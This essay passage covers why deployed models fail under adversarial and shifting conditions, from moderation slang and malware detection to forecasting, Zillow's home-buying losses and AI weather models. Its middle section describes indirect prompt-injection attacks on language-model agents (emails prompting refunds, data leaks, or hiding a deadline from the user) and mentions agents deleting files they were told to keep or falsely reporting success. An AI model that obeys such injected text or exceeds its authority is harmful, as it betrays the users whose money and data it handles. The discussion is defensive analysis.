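Platforms that remove forbidden posts have the same problem with language. If a platform removes posts that offer a drug by name, sellers switch to a misspelling, then to a nickname or an emoji, and each removal shows them what to avoid. Buyers have to learn the new code, so it spreads. Sellers now use the snowflake emoji, which used to mean winter, to advertise drugs, and a filter trained before this change will miss it. If the platform then bans the emoji, it will also remove legitimate posts, such as those about skiing.

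Moderators can still read a post after the filter has removed it, which gives them one advantage over banks. If they know the current slang, they can review a random sample of removed posts to estimate how many the filter removed by mistake.

### When defenders can keep up

Defenders also adapt, and few companies would leave a detector unchanged for four years. Updates and extra checks can greatly lower the remaining risk, but they don't lower baseline exposure, since the attackers are still there.

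Kan and colleagues measured how much updating Drebin helps. Each month they labelled the newest apps that Drebin classified with the least certainty, then retrained it.

| Apps labelled over four years | F1 over four years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 1,993 (1%) | 0.63 |
| 10,052 (5%) | 0.70 |
| 50,355 (25%) | 0.76 |
| 201,490 (all) | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Setting aside 29,391 doubtful apps for people to check, without retraining, raised the score only to 0.54. *McNdroid* also found that performance depends on the updating method. With 400 labels a month, one method kept an F1 of about 71% on apps from 2018 to 2025, while another scored 21%. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) likewise links performance to the retraining policy.

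People may be able to label only about 1% of submitted apps by hand. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can review 80 a day, or 0.8%. Both estimates are old, and Google can presumably review more than an average company. *REPLICANT* (2026) finds that retraining on new samples and training against deliberate evasion solve largely separate problems, and that a detector needs both.

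How much faster retraining helps depends on what causes the delay. Suppose that thieves need *a* days to find a new trick after each update, and that the defender needs *d* days to notice it and respond. The share of time during which some trick works is:

d / (a + d)

If thieves need 10 days to find a new trick, chargebacks take 30 days to reveal it and retraining the model takes another 5, thieves have a working trick 35/45 = 78% of the time. Cutting retraining to one day lowers this only to 76%. If investigators could confirm new frauds within 5 days, the figure would fall to 50%, even if retraining still took 5 days. A company in this position should therefore hire investigators before it buys faster computers.

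Layered checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss 10% of frauds, only 0.1% get past all three, but if all three miss the same frauds, 10% get through. The 6,315 files in EMBER2024 that got past 70 antivirus products show that real checks can be far from independent. If each product had independently missed half of all new malware, the chance of a given file passing them all would have been about one in a billion trillion. The products probably share weaknesses, and malware authors can test a file against all of them at once.

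A second layer can also protect honest customers. Daredevil passed 61% of the payments that the app had flagged and might otherwise have refused. The first filter can therefore be strict without driving away so many people.

Finally, a defender can make each attempt more expensive or inconvenient. Suppose a stolen card costs a thief $10, a successful fraud earns $200, and a refusal makes the card worthless. If 8% of attempts succeed, each card brings in $16 on average and the thief carries on. If a better filter halves the success rate, the average falls to $8, which is less than the card costs. If attempts were free, the thief would respond to the same improvement by trying twice as often. A bank that lets people retake a selfie without limit therefore benefits much less from a better detector than one that asks them to visit a branch after three failures. However, customers with poor cameras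 will also have to make that trip.

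## Language-model assistants and agents

A letting agency, which rents out flats for their owners, might start with a language model that answers staff questions from the agency's handbook. Only employees can type questions or edit the handbook, so the model rarely gets a hostile or very strange input. The agency might then have the model summarise tenants' emails, give it access to their records, and finally let it send replies and refund deposits. By then the model is an agent, and its baseline exposure is far higher than at the start, even though the model hasn't changed.

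### From answering questions to acting

For each step, the agency can ask who is able to influence what the model reads and what they could gain.

| What the model does | Who can influence its inputs | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the handbook | Employees | Very little |
| Also reads incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | A misleading summary |
| Also looks up tenants' records | Anyone who knows the address | Private data, if any of the model's output leaves the agency |
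| Also sends email and refunds deposits | Anyone who knows the address | Private data and money |

Exposure rises most when the model starts reading email, because strangers can then supply inputs. Access to records and the power to act mainly make failures more severe, but they also increase adversarial pressure by giving strangers more reason to attack.

Prompt injection makes an ordinary email dangerous. The model receives the employee's request and the email as one continuous text. It is trained to carry out the request and only read the email, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. When it does, the sender can use whatever access the agency gave the model. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the model. In a *direct* attack, the person chatting with the model tries to make it break its rules.

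### A small chance, many times over

If a hidden instruction works on the agency's model only 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile emails works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the same formula used for the coffee growers' repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

One agency could take a very long time to receive that many. If it gets 200 emails a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, it will receive about seven hostile emails a year, and the chance that any of them works is under 1%. If a software company runs the same assistant for 1,000 such agencies, they will receive about 7,300 hostile emails a year between them, and the company should expect about seven successful attacks. The company therefore has to worry about a weakness that most of its customers would never notice.

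The formula assumes that the emails are independent, but they often aren't, because attackers learn from their failures and copy each other. Suppose that one attack text in a thousand works every time and the rest never work. If all 1,000 hostile emails contain the same text, the chance of any success is only 0.1%, but if one succeeds, they all do. The average number of successes is one, the same as if the emails were independent. An agency that can survive one wrong refund but not a thousand should worry more about the copied text, even though the chance of any success is lower.

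### 1.8 million attempts

In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran what was then the largest public competition in attacking AI agents. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents built on 22 models. The agents used simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and attackers tried to make it buy a gun. In others, they tried to make agents leak private data or produce forbidden content.

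More than 62,000 of the roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and attackers broke every model repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the gap was wider, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so some of the gap may come from which scenarios they picked.

These percentages look too high, since 62,000 out of 1.8 million is only 3.4%. This is likely because the paper counts successes per user session, and one session can contain several attempts.

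The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given a single attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when given ten. The attacks had all worked before, so these are the rates that someone with a stock of proven attacks could achieve, and a beginner would probably succeed much less often.

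### Attacks that the user doesn't see

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan competition, held in late 2025 and limited to indirect attacks. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. For example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, one of which contains an attack. The agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user never learns of the deadline.

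| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The success rates are nearly the same, but the second competition had a harder goal, newer models and far fewer attackers, so the similar rates don't show that agents had failed to improve.

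Attackers in the second competition succeeded most often against agents that call other software (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

The participants knew more than a real attacker would. They saw the whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause, while someone who emails a letting agency would have to guess how its agent works. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. However, they didn't study attacks that unfold over several exchanges, which might work better.

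One model can have very different success rates depending on what a tester counts.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met all the criteria for success | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, hidden or not | About 2% | About 16% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Successes with attacks already proven on at least one model | 2.5% | 45% |

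The 2% is the 0.5% divided by the share of harmful actions that also met the other criteria, about 24%. The second row is the relevant one for an agency that would lose money whether or not the agent hid the payment. The third row is more informative if the agency expects an attacker who will keep trying.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 also show how misleading the independence assumption can be. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts against the model in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others, attackers would be expected to succeed in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Part of the difference is because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly. The rest is probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. An average over all scenarios would therefore overstate the danger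 for some uses and understate it for others.

Different models also share weaknesses. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A second model that checks the first one's work may therefore miss the same attacks.

### Later rounds and what their scores mean

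Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. The attacks in these rounds aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking or destroying data, taking over a system, or making unintended payments. Reflection is also helping to sponsor a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. The contest should be closer to real use than a test of the model alone.

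Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios and attackers change. A developer's own test may differ even more. It might automatically try 100 fixed attacks on each scenario, while people competing for money change their approach after each failure. A buyer who reads that attacks on a new model succeed 1% of the time needs to know how many attempts the testers made, whether they could adapt their attacks, and whether the 1% is a share of attempts or of scenarios.

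The published figures also go out of date quickly. By late November 2026, Zvi was writing in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* about OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, all newer than the models in the table above.

### Incidents in customer service, office software and coding

In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer didn't honour the offer. The chatbot could only write text, so the failure was merely embarrassing. If it had been able to issue contracts, the same conversation could have led to a costly dispute.

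Some other chatbot mistakes are accuracy problems rather than robustness failures. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. This was an accuracy problem because he had asked an ordinary question.

An attack on office software does not require a conversation. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email that made Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The case shows that such an attack was possible, but not that criminals were using it.

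Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as public code, bug reports and documentation, and they can often run commands on a programmer's computer. In July 2025, someone submitted a change to the public source code of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, and it became part of an official release. The change contained instructions to delete files and cloud resources, but according to Amazon, an error in the code stopped them from running. Because the attack came through the assistant's own software, a company would have been vulnerable even if it had checked every document the assistant read.

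*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, cites research that describes prompt injection as a documented problem in systems already in use. Like other incident records, the articles can't show how often it happens.

An agent can exceed its authority without any hostile or unfamiliar input, for instance by deleting files that its user told it to keep. This is a different kind of failure from a robustness failure, and robustness tests may not reveal it.

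### Odd wording, accents and changed tools

Most of the letting agency's tenants aren't trying to fool the agent, but, as with a medical chatbot, they can type whatever they like, including things it doesn't handle well. One tenant asks to "end my tenancy", while another writes "we're off in June, what do you need from us?" Suppose the agent correctly handles 95% of requests in standard wording and 80% of the others. If 30% of tenants use unusual wording, the overall rate is 90.5%, but a test that uses only phrases written by the agency's staff would show 95%. The agency can avoid this overestimate by testing the agent on old emails from tenants.

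Speech is harder, because the software first has to turn sound into text. In 2024, McDonald's ended a trial of automated ordering at more than 100 American drive-throughs. CNBC reported that the system had trouble with accents and dialects. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognition systems from five large companies got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Newer systems make fewer errors, but even a small difference in the error rate per word can have a large effect on a whole order. If a system gets 2% of words wrong, and errors are independent, it will transcribe a ten-word order perfectly 82% of the time. If it gets 10% wrong, it will do so 35% of the time. Many errors are harmless, such as a misheard "please", but a misheard "no peanuts" could be dangerous.

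Exposure in voice ordering depends heavily on location. A restaurant beside a motorway serves people from all over the country, often with engines running in the background, so recordings from a quiet suburban branch would be a poor test. Some customers also play tricks on the system. In 2025, Taco Bell said it was reconsidering where to use its voice-ordering system after complaints and pranks, including an order for 18,000 cups of water.

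Agents also depend on other software, which can change without warning. Suppose the agency's calendar provider switches its date format, so that "03/04" now means 4 March instead of 3 April. An ordinary program might also misread the date, but many other changes, such as a renamed column, would make it stop with an error. A language model is more likely to guess what the new column means and carry on. This is useful when the guess is right, but after a wrong guess the agent may book a plumber for the wrong flat and report success. The agency can test for this by renaming a column or delaying a reply in a copy of its software and checking whether the agent notices.

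### Long tasks

Longer tasks increase exposure because the agent reads more pages and uses more tools, so it is more likely to encounter something odd or hostile. The agent's own mistakes also create unfamiliar conditions. If it saves a file in the wrong place early on, later steps start from a situation its developers may never have tested.

Small error rates also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, but 200 steps only about 13%. If it notices and repairs half its errors, the figure for 200 steps rises to about 37%.

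The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks weren't designed to measure horizons that long. The model's 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to a second-hand account, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

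Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all. He has a point, since few agencies would accept an agent that got half its refunds wrong. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. If such a curve passed through 50% for 16-hour tasks and 80% for three-hour tasks, it would reach 95% for tasks of about half an hour and 99% for tasks of about four minutes. The last two figures are rough extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

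An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would have helped only with the mixed group. The agency therefore learns more by running an agent several times on each of its own tasks than by looking up a model's average success rate.

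METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the figure follows METR's usual measure, "can finish" means that the models succeed half the time. Faisal adds that the models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

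### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of a new model, but only 35% when launching it and 25% when writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*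 adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real tasks that agents can handle, and that the gap is growing. The gap is real, but the two sets of figures measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and work faster, so a task that takes them four hours may be harder than a four-hour task at METR.

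Task difficulty also accounts for part of the gap, since some real tasks are too hard for the agent even when they look familiar. To separate difficulty from poor robustness, a company could give the agent the same task in a tidy version and a messy one, with an outdated document or a slow tool added. The difference between the two success rates would measure the agent's sensitivity to those conditions.

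### Better models and wider permissions

Some newer and larger models are harder to attack. In the second competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Anthropic's smallest model, 1.0% on its medium one and 0.5% on its largest. When the organisers tried proven attacks on two generations of Google's models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

General ability is still a poor guide to robustness. Among the competition's models, those with higher scores on a difficult science test had slightly fewer successful attacks against them, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on one and 4.8% on the other. The spring 2025 competition also found only a limited link between ability and robustness.

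A better model lowers sensitivity, but the agent's inputs and permissions stay the same unless its owner changes them. Owners often do, because a more capable agent is more useful. Suppose a new model cuts the success rate of attacks from 0.5% to 0.2%. In response, the letting agency allows the agent to browse the web, exposing it to ten times as many hostile items. The agency should expect four times as many successful attacks as before.

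Use of agents can grow quickly. According to OpenAI's figures, the median researcher's daily use, valued at the company's list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026, to $2,400. These figures don't measure agents' permissions, but an agent that does more work will usually read more text and take more actions.

On this evidence, widening an assistant's permissions can easily cancel out the benefit of a better model. The newer Gemini cut the success rate of proven attacks to about a third, but an owner can grant enough new permissions in an afternoon to more than triple the number of hostile inputs the assistant receives.

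Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. The letting agency could allow refunds only to the bank account the tenant gave when signing the lease. A hidden instruction in an email would then not be enough to steal a deposit. This limit is part of the agent's permissions, so it lowers baseline exposure.

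The agency should count employee approval of each refund separately, as a safeguard. Approval works only if the employee sees the actual amount and account number, because a successful attack can also change how the agent describes the payment.

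## Forecasting, credit and pricing

Models used to forecast demand, lend money or set prices can fail because the world changes after training, even when customers are honest and equipment works. A new tax alters what people buy, higher interest rates make loans harder to repay, and a warming climate brings heat that no local weather station has recorded. Exposure depends on how quickly such changes happen and how far ahead the model has to predict.

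### Slow drift and sudden breaks

Suppose a supermarket forecasts next month's oat milk sales by averaging recent months, and sales are growing by about 1% a month. An average of the last 12 months is centred six and a half months before the forecast month, so the forecast will be about 6.5% too low. An average of the last three months would be only 2% too low, though a single odd week would affect it more. The supermarket can correct for steady drift because the error is about the same every month.

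A sudden break is harder to handle. If a rival opens next door and sales fall by 20% overnight, forecasts based on a three-month or 12-month average are both 25% too high at first. The three-month average recovers fully after three months, while the 12-month average is still 12.5% too high after six. A model that copies last year's figure for the same month can miss an unusual month and then repeat that month's figure in its forecast a year later.

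The COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed electricity demand. Grid operators plan from day-ahead forecasts, which mostly use the weather, the calendar and past consumption. None of these showed that offices had closed. The International Energy Agency estimated in its *Global Energy Review 2020* that full lockdowns cut electricity demand by 20% or more. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) added data on people's movements and pooled what their models learned in different regions in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In simulations for parts of the US and Europe, their method did more than three times as well as conventional ones.

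Electricity forecasters can also recover quickly, because they learn the true demand within a day. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) kept adjusting their models as new data came in and used data from Italy, where the lockdown had begun about a week earlier. Both steps reduced forecast errors.

### Five years of misleading credit records

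The problem developed more slowly for lenders. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about 35% of banks said that the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse. Government help also made a clean credit record less informative. The United States paused payments on federal student loans in March 2020. Payments resumed in autumn 2023, but the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus for another year. As a result, for more than four years, credit records did not show which borrowers could not afford their student loans.

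Missed payments began to reappear in credit reports in early 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that in the first quarter of that year, more than 2.2 million borrowers who had newly fallen behind lost over 100 points from their credit scores, which typically range from 300 to 850. More than a million of them lost at least 150 points.

Not all of these borrowers had been in trouble the whole time, and some may have missed the news that payments had resumed. But a lender who used those scores to approve a car loan in 2023 relied on a record that lacked one of the most useful warning signs. Comparing old and new inputs would not have revealed this, because the policy had kept the inputs looking healthy.

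### What Zillow used its forecasts for

Zillow is an American property website known for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce (Zillow Group, 2021).

On the earnings call that day, Zillow Group (2021) explained that it had needed to forecast home prices three to six months ahead, so a good estimate of current value was not enough for this business. It had aimed to keep its average margin on homes within two percentage points of breaking even. The margin was 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021, and the company expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter.

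The second-quarter profit missed the target by more than three percentage points, so it was also a sign that the forecasts were failing. A company that investigates only its losses would overlook such a sign.

Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. These figures are for estimates of current value, so they don't measure how well Zillow predicted prices several months later.

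The table combines the company's figures with the numbers of homes bought and sold from Michigan Public (2021).

| Zillow Offers in 2021 | |
|---|---|
| Homes bought, third quarter | 9,680 |
| Homes sold, third quarter | 3,032 |
| Write-down, third quarter | About $304 million |
| Further losses expected, fourth quarter | $240–265 million |
| Write-down, whole year | $407.9 million |
| Pre-tax loss of the segment, whole year | $881.5 million |

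A write-down lowers the value of assets in a company's accounts. Zillow wrote its homes down because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The $304 million write-down equals about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter.

The write-down also relied on forecasts of resale prices, which seem to have been too pessimistic. The full-year total leaves only about $104 million for the other three quarters, although Zillow had expected to lose at least $240 million in the fourth quarter alone. Zillow Group later confirmed that its losses on unsold homes were lower than expected.

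The write-down also accounts for less than half of the segment's loss. The segment had already lost $320 million in 2020, before the forecasting failure of 2021.

### Model, managers or market

On the call, Zillow's finance chief said the forecasts had lagged behind fast-rising prices in the first half of the year. Prices then kept rising, but much more slowly. If a model expects prices to rise by 2% a month and they rise by 0.5%, its forecast will be about 4.5% too high after three months and 9% too high after six, even though no home has lost value.

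Other evidence suggests that the market really did change. Using Bank of America data, Fortune (2021) reports that the number of homes sold for between $250,000 and $500,000 was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that this growth had since fallen to about 3%. (These figures are for the number of sales, not for prices.)

Zillow's managers may also have caused some of the losses. Investors suing the company allege that it deliberately paid more than its algorithm recommended. A complaint published by the law firm KTMC (2026) alleges that managers thought the model was pricing homes too low and causing Zillow to miss its purchasing targets. Court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) submitted to the US Supreme Court summarise allegations that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% under a plan called "Project Ketchup", after which purchases more than doubled in a single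 quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and the range of work it gave them, and that many then turned down its renovation jobs.

If contractors did turn down the work, the delays would have made forecasting harder, since a three-month delay in renovating a home would have meant predicting its price three months further ahead. Zillow blamed the backlog partly on shortages of labour and materials.

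No court has decided whether these allegations are true. WLF, which had supported Zillow's appeal, reports in *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026) that the Supreme Court declined on 5 October 2026 to review the ruling that lets the investors sue as a group. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026).

With records for each home, an analyst could separate the managers' decisions from the forecasting error. Leaving aside the costs of renovation and sale:

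overpayment = (offer − model's price) + (model's price − resale price)

If the model priced a home at $400,000, a manager raised the offer to $420,000, and the home sold for $395,000, Zillow would have overpaid by $25,000, of which $20,000 came from the manager and $5,000 from the forecast. The public figures don't include the model's prices, so nobody outside the case can do this calculation. An average increase close to the alleged maximum of 7% could account for the entire expected loss of 5% to 7%, while an average increase of 1% would mean that most of the loss had other causes.

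Even that calculation would not show whether the forecasting error came from a bad model or an unpredictable market. Comparing Zillow's forecasts with other companies' forecasts for the same homes and months would be one way to find out. Opendoor, a rival that carried on buying homes, lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply. This suggests that the business was risky whichever model a company used.

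Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the call that the company could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. But he thought the business would have to become many times larger to make steady profits, and at that size an error of the same percentage would have put the whole company at risk. The case is therefore weak evidence about how good pricing models were in 2021, but it clearly shows how much harm a forecasting error can do when a company buys thousands of homes based on its forecasts.

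### Storms stronger than any in the record

Some events are missing from the training data because they are rare. If a flood of a certain size comes once a century on average, a 40-year record has a 67% chance of not containing one (0.99⁴⁰). Climate change makes the record even less representative. If warming turns a once-a-century flood into one that comes every 25 years, the chance of seeing it in the next decade rises from about 10% to 34%.

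In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI weather model, FourCastNet, forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above (winds of more than 110 mph). They then tested both on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

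Both versions forecast global weather about equally well overall, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms. Sun said that this version detected a coming storm but always predicted a Category 2. A weather service that compared only average scores would have seen almost no difference between the versions and could have given a coastal city a badly misleading warning.

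The team also trained versions without the strong storms from one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some success with Category 5 storms in that region, so they must have learned something useful from strong storms elsewhere. For cyclones, then, an event missing from the whole world's record is a more serious gap than one missing only from the local record. The experiment used only one type of model, though Sun and colleagues expect similar results from others that learn in much the same way.

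*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models had larger errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. Their forecasts tended to be too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, and the errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. A physics-based model has an advantage because its equations for moving air still apply at temperatures never measured in a given place, although scientists tune parts of such models to past weather too.

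AI models often beat physics-based models on other measures, including some for dangerous weather. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's newer cyclone model had an average error of 165 nautical miles when forecasting a storm's position five days ahead, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami.

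These results don't contradict the experiment with the missing storms, because a hurricane's path depends largely on the winds around it, which can be ordinary even when the hurricane is exceptional. A weather service could reasonably trust an AI model's forecast of a storm's path while checking its forecast of the storm's strength against a physics-based one.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

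Weather doesn't react to forecasts, but customers, borrowers and sellers do. Suppose a lender charges people more if its model rates them as risky, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. For one group of borrowers, the relation might be:

actual default rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

In this example, each percentage point added to the predicted default rate leads the lender to set prices that raise the actual rate by 0.5 points. If the model predicts that 4% of the group will default, 6% will. The lender retrains the model on the new results, so it predicts 6%, and 7% default. After several more rounds, the prediction and the outcome meet at 8%. The model is now accurate, but the lender's own prices cause half of the defaults it predicts. If each added point raised the actual rate by 1.2 points instead of 0.5, every round of retraining would push the default rate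 higher.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction* in their paper of that name. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model and the model's error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. As the example shows, a stable model need not be the best one for the lender or the borrowers. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem, but the lender could detect it by charging a small random group the standard rate and comparing defaults.

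A company's offers can also change which cases it ends up with. Suppose three homes are each worth $400,000, and a company offers what its model says they are worth: $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The model's average error is zero. But if the owners know what their homes are worth and want a little more, only the third will sell, and the company will overpay for it by $20,000. A test on past sales would not reveal this, because it would include all three homes.

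Zillow may have had this problem, since Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it, though many of those who refused could have had different reasons. A buyer can check for the problem by comparing the model's errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused the offer and later sold to someone else.

### How American banks check their models

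From 2011, American banks followed regulators' guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losing money by relying on a model. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A bulletin from the OCC, one of those regulators, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

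Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Experts who are independent enough to object examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They also do *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. For example, if a bank predicted that 3% of a year's borrowers would default and 4.5% did, it would check whether the gap exceeded a limit it had set in advance. The tests can include data from a later period than the training data.

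Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether changes in its products, clients or the market have made it less reliable. If they have, the bank can adjust or rebuild the model, or apply an *overlay*, a correction to the model's output. Zillow's managers allegedly used overlays too, which isn't improper in itself. The agencies add that when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the bank should compare the results of that judgement with real outcomes. The same test would suit an overlay, because a manager who adds 5% to every offer is making a forecast that the company can check like any other.

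The agencies also ask banks to consider risks across all their models together. If a bank's mortgage, car loan and credit card models all assume that unemployment will stay low, a recession can make them all fail at once.

Like the Delphi study, the guidance uses "exposure" in its own sense. It uses "model exposure" to mean how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions, for example because the output affects a large portfolio. This meaning is closer to severity than to baseline exposure.

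The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, so a bank that uses a language model to read loan applications has to set its own controls for that model. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

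### Short horizons, quick answers and small decisions

An organisation can lower its exposure by changing what it uses a forecast for. The table compares some typical uses.

| Use | How far ahead | When the answer is known | What it takes to undo a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | One day | The next day | Changing power station output |
| Prices in an online shop | Hours | Within hours | Changing the price |
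| Buying homes to resell | Three to six months | When each home sells | Selling, perhaps at a loss |
| Lending | A year or more | About a year later | Usually impossible once the money is lent |

Shortening the forecast horizon lowers baseline exposure because less can change in that time. A shop that reorders every week needs to forecast only the next week or so, while one that orders winter coats in spring has to guess what people will want eight months later. Paying a supplier extra for faster delivery may therefore be a better investment than a more sophisticated model.

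Fast feedback limits how many decisions an organisation makes before it notices that a model has failed, though it doesn't prevent the failure. A company that buys homes to resell could sell a few within weeks as a test, instead of waiting for the whole batch. Buying fewer homes at a time also limits the harm. If the company buys 100 homes a month and pays 7% too much, it can discover the error at a small fraction of what it would cost on 3,000 homes.

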